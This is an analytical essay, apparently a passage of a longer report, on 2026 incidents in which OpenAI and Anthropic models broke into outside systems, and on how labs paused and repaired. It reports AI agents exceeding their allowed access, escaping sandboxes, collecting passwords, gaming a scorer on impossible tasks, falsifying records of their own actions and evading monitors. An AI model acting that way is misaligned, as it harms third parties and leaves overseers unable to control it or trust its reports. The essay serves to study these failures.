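Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who had invented Magma and Alex four years earlier. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to do properly, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, while others refused. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the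 records the team evaluated contained a small falsification.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems without permission. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

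The Hugging Face attack was a warning shot in the sense used here, because it did real harm that people noticed and survived. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot.

### Eight weeks of signs

OpenAI had plenty of warning. Agents first messaged each other on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it and closed some of the gaps, which also wiped the messages. The tests then resumed. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

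The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face had already caught the intruder and had announced the attack three days earlier, without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

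None of the four accounts closely describes this failure. Cotra's Magma, Yudkowsky's DeepMind and the companies in Christiano's stories each act like one person who sees a warning sign and responds well or badly. At OpenAI, some people saw the sign and others had to decide whether to restart the tests. Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms is the closest match, but the students in the smoke experiment it describes could all see the danger, whereas the people repairing OpenAI's service apparently thought it was an ordinary security problem.

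OpenAI supplied the account of who knew what. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company had handled the incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Still, the company had little reason to invent an account that makes it look bad.

Anthropic traced its incidents partly to two faults in its models: a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, and a habit of interpreting evidence conveniently, as when a model went on believing that a real system was part of a simulation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. Yet Anthropic also wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Carlsmith's worry about systems that pass their tests and misbehave in other circumstances applies here even if no model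 deliberately deceived its testers.

These signs were fairly easy to detect with the right software. OpenAI already had a tool that checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the version it had by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents of 2026 were much less patient than Alex, and developers who looked could have caught them. That is good news about this generation of systems, but it leaves open whether a more capable system would be as easy to catch, the point Cotra's readers disagreed on.

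### Escapes that nobody approved

Agents running on OpenAI's research model gave themselves access to the outside world, though nobody at OpenAI had decided to release the model. In the incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July, testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but somebody had mistakenly left the connection open in a test environment run by another organisation. The UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Only this last case was a deployment by the definition used here.

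The break-ins fit poorly with risk models in which the danger begins when a company chooses to deploy. Cotra's scenario leaves out escape during training, and in Christiano's, companies choose each step in handing over control. The break-ins fit better with Carlsmith's "unintentional deployment" and with Yudkowsky's list, in which a system may escape while people are still learning what it can do.

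The incidents also show the limits of holding back a release. In April, Gizmodo reports, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks. This was a clear case of developer restraint, and it came before any of the incidents became known. But testers and selected partners still used models in the Mythos line, and Mythos 5 took its unauthorised actions while a tester was using it.

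The companies had also concentrated on release. OpenAI protected the products it sold, and focused its monitoring on training runs and its own programmers' use of agents. When it later repeated the test conditions, it found that using the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but later found that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

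Part of the difficulty is that testers have to weaken a model's safeguards to learn what an attacker could do with it. A developer that tests every model before release must therefore run the most dangerous version first. It can avoid this only by deciding, without test results, that the model is too dangerous to test.

The decision to restart the tests in early July was the closest thing to a deployment decision in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

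### Pauses and releases

Both companies stopped some of their work over the following months, and both started again.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and says that its largest planned run is still on hold |
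| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 31 August | Anthropic says that it paused some tests and training, most of which have resumed |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a wider pause after a research model gains limited internet access |
| 28 September | News reports say that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most advanced models |
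| 30 November | Anthropic says that it has delayed training its next model from November to January |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, as well as early evidence that Astra, the company's next model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

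OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company judged that its new safeguards were sufficient, and at first allowed only a small group of testers to use the most advanced hacking abilities. Willison (2026) quotes the launch announcement, which promised Astra to a limited set of organisations that day and to all ChatGPT subscribers on the main paid plans over the following days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI released it about six weeks after tracing the break-in to its own agents, knowing that its tests could leak and that Astra was better at hacking than its previous model.

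The second pause was shorter but covered more. After a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company then set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy route that agents could use undetected by its monitors. It fixed the flaws, resumed training on 1 October, and announced the resumption three weeks later.

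OpenAI went further than a pause with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned public release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It also paused its own cyber tests for a short time and its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the artificial settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Both kinds of test were running again by the end of August, though Anthropic still held back some high-risk environments for manual review.

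Anthropic's six-week delay in the autumn was different because no incident caused it. The delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before it began. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, such a delay would use up nearly half of it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay did not affect models already on sale, and smaller internal research also continued. Amodei said that Anthropic would wait longer if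 it was not satisfied by January.

#### What the pauses say about racing

Read literally, Cotra's racing forward assumption did not describe OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, because both paused while their systems were still far too weak to defeat humanity. But her argument depends only on developers eventually building systems that could defeat humanity, without having taken special measures. A pause of a few weeks delays those systems, but it affects her conclusion only if the developer uses the time to become safer, or if the pause shows that the developer would also stop for longer when more was at stake.

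Nobody can tell yet whether it shows the second. A company gives up far less by stopping for two weeks after a limited data theft than by abandoning a system that might make it the most powerful company in the world. The temptation to continue would be greater in Cotra's scenario, but so would the danger, and a company that pauses over a limited theft might reasonably stop for good over something worse.

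OpenAI's shelved release is the strongest evidence against reading Cotra's premise as a description of how developers actually behave. Magma, the hypothetical company in Cotra's scenario, would have trained away the fault and then released the system in good faith. OpenAI may yet do the same with a later version, and it kept selling new models. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that in December the company agreed to offer Astra to more developers and businesses, along with the model Sol 6.2.

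Christiano's 2022 forecasts are easier to compare with events because he gave lengths of time. He expected concern to delay development by three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, and Anthropic's delay is at least 42. Both figures are below three months, but his forecast covered the whole period before a possible catastrophe, and developers may pause again. He also expected between 5% and 50% of investment to go to alignment. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That is a large share for one safeguard, but it covers only part of the company's spending, so it can't be used to test his forecast.

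### Whether the repairs go deep enough

After the attack, OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. It also began changing its rewards so that models earn reward for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and stopping safely. This addresses a cause of the attack. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

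OpenAI tested whether such measures worked by simulating the incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same test and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the new model the world's most "aligned model".

Cotra would want to know whether Astra had lost the tendency or had learned to recognise the temptation. Because the test resembles a famous incident that the company had just studied in detail, it is more useful for checking a particular repair than for predicting other behaviour. The doubt is more serious because, a few weeks later, Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope, which OpenAI had praised Astra for doing. At the least, OpenAI could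 not safely assume that a good result for one model would hold for the next. However, its tests found the problem before release, as they should.

The monitors have their own weakness, because much of what they read is the model's written reasoning. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Astra seems to do less of its thinking in writing, which leaves researchers less to examine. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several further flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, found during a trial review earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

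Anthropic's response looks least like Magma's. In February, months before its incidents came to light, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun to cheat for reward, and went back to a version from three days earlier. Magma would have penalised the cheating and continued training. In April Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month, checked them for faults and flagged more than 10% of those in use. When it added a monitor to its training after the summer incidents, it adapted the monitor to avoid giving models a reason to learn to hide from it, as had happened in OpenAI's 2025 experiment.

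Anthropic also tested its explanation of the incidents. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the same model before that training nor the company's public models behaved nearly as badly. This supports Cotra's claim that rewarding successful cheating can produce a system that does much worse things. It also supports Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky that researchers can reproduce a dangerous fault and study it before a system is strong enough to be deadly. However, another AI system simulated the outside world in these tests, so they may not show how the model would behave against real targets.

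By the autumn of 2026, the naive safety effort assumption fit neither company well. Both were specifically trying to prevent systems from escaping, and both had invited or planned independent review. Karnofsky's more cautious version of Magma fits them better, because it delays its own systems, guards them against theft and worries about its rivals.

Christiano's 2021 story matches the repairs most closely. In it, people find a fault, fix it competently and resume, and the fixes do some good. The trouble comes when the machines' work grows too complicated for people to follow, and small versions of that difficulty have already appeared. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them, and some reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms. Wijk and colleagues had so many long records to read that they delegated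 much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. People still reached a clear explanation of the Hugging Face attack, although they already needed AI systems to understand what other AI systems had done. The repairs have therefore not yet failed in the way Christiano feared.

### Whether restraint spread

Yudkowsky thinks one careful company's behaviour matters much less than whether the others stop too, and mostly the others did not stop. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, as 9to5Mac reported, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. During OpenAI's second pause, Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported on 30 September that Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI expected many outside models, including ones that anyone can download, to soon reach abilities "comparable"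 to those of its escaped agents. That expectation is very close to item 4 of Yudkowsky's list.

Anthropic looked for its own incidents because OpenAI had published one, and what it found led it to pause, so the two companies' decisions to hold back were not independent. OpenAI helped the warning spread by disclosing the attack, letting outside researchers read more than a thousand of its agents' records, and telling over 100 organisations by October about unauthorised activity by its agents. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from being so open in future, and that this affected how they edited their report. If disclosure harms the companies that do it, the next company may learn less from others' incidents.

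Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The change came in a revised Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Christiano had promoted commitments like the old pledge in 2023, and Cotra and Yudkowsky would expect a company under pressure from rivals to drop one.

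Yet Anthropic paused some of its work that summer, and in the autumn it delayed training a new model although its lead was at most a few months. A company can evidently hold back without a rule that forces it to. Still, the rule would have let competitors and governments know in advance when the company would stop. Without it, they have to rely on its managers' judgement each time.

Some of those managers asked for less freedom. In late July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused them of trying to shape regulation in their own favour, being naive about China, and asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. The last criticism is partly fair,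 but if Yudkowsky is right about rivals, one company stopping achieves little, and someone who sincerely feared the technology would ask for a limit on everyone. The request alone doesn't show who was sincere. The companies' costly pauses are somewhat better evidence, though a company also benefits when its products don't break into other firms.

In August, Anthropic drew the same distinction between choosing safety over speed within one company and agreeing on limits across the industry. For industry-wide limits, it wanted a mechanism that outsiders could verify. By November, Amodei was proposing a federal law. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists its main elements as risk assessments before training, independent testing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve AI, and control over the pace of development. The law would let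 regulators block training as well as sales, which would cover the kind of danger that appeared in July. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman replied within hours with their own proposal for flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence.

Several forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) expected regulation to develop once AI became a risk. These proposals only partly fit that expectation, because at the end of November the companies were still asking for the law. Four months is a short time for a legislature, so the forecasters could still be right. Yudkowsky could also still be right that such measures are too weak, since Amodei's plan would let companies keep building stronger systems if they met the conditions.

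McCaslin and colleagues' later question, whether developers would have to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050, is more directly relevant to the break-ins. OpenAI stopped its agents and locked away the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Some of those agents had been collecting passwords and access for the group to use. It is debatable whether this counts as seeking power, and unclear whether stopping the agents cost the $5 million the question requires, but the events of 2026 may have mostly answered the question.
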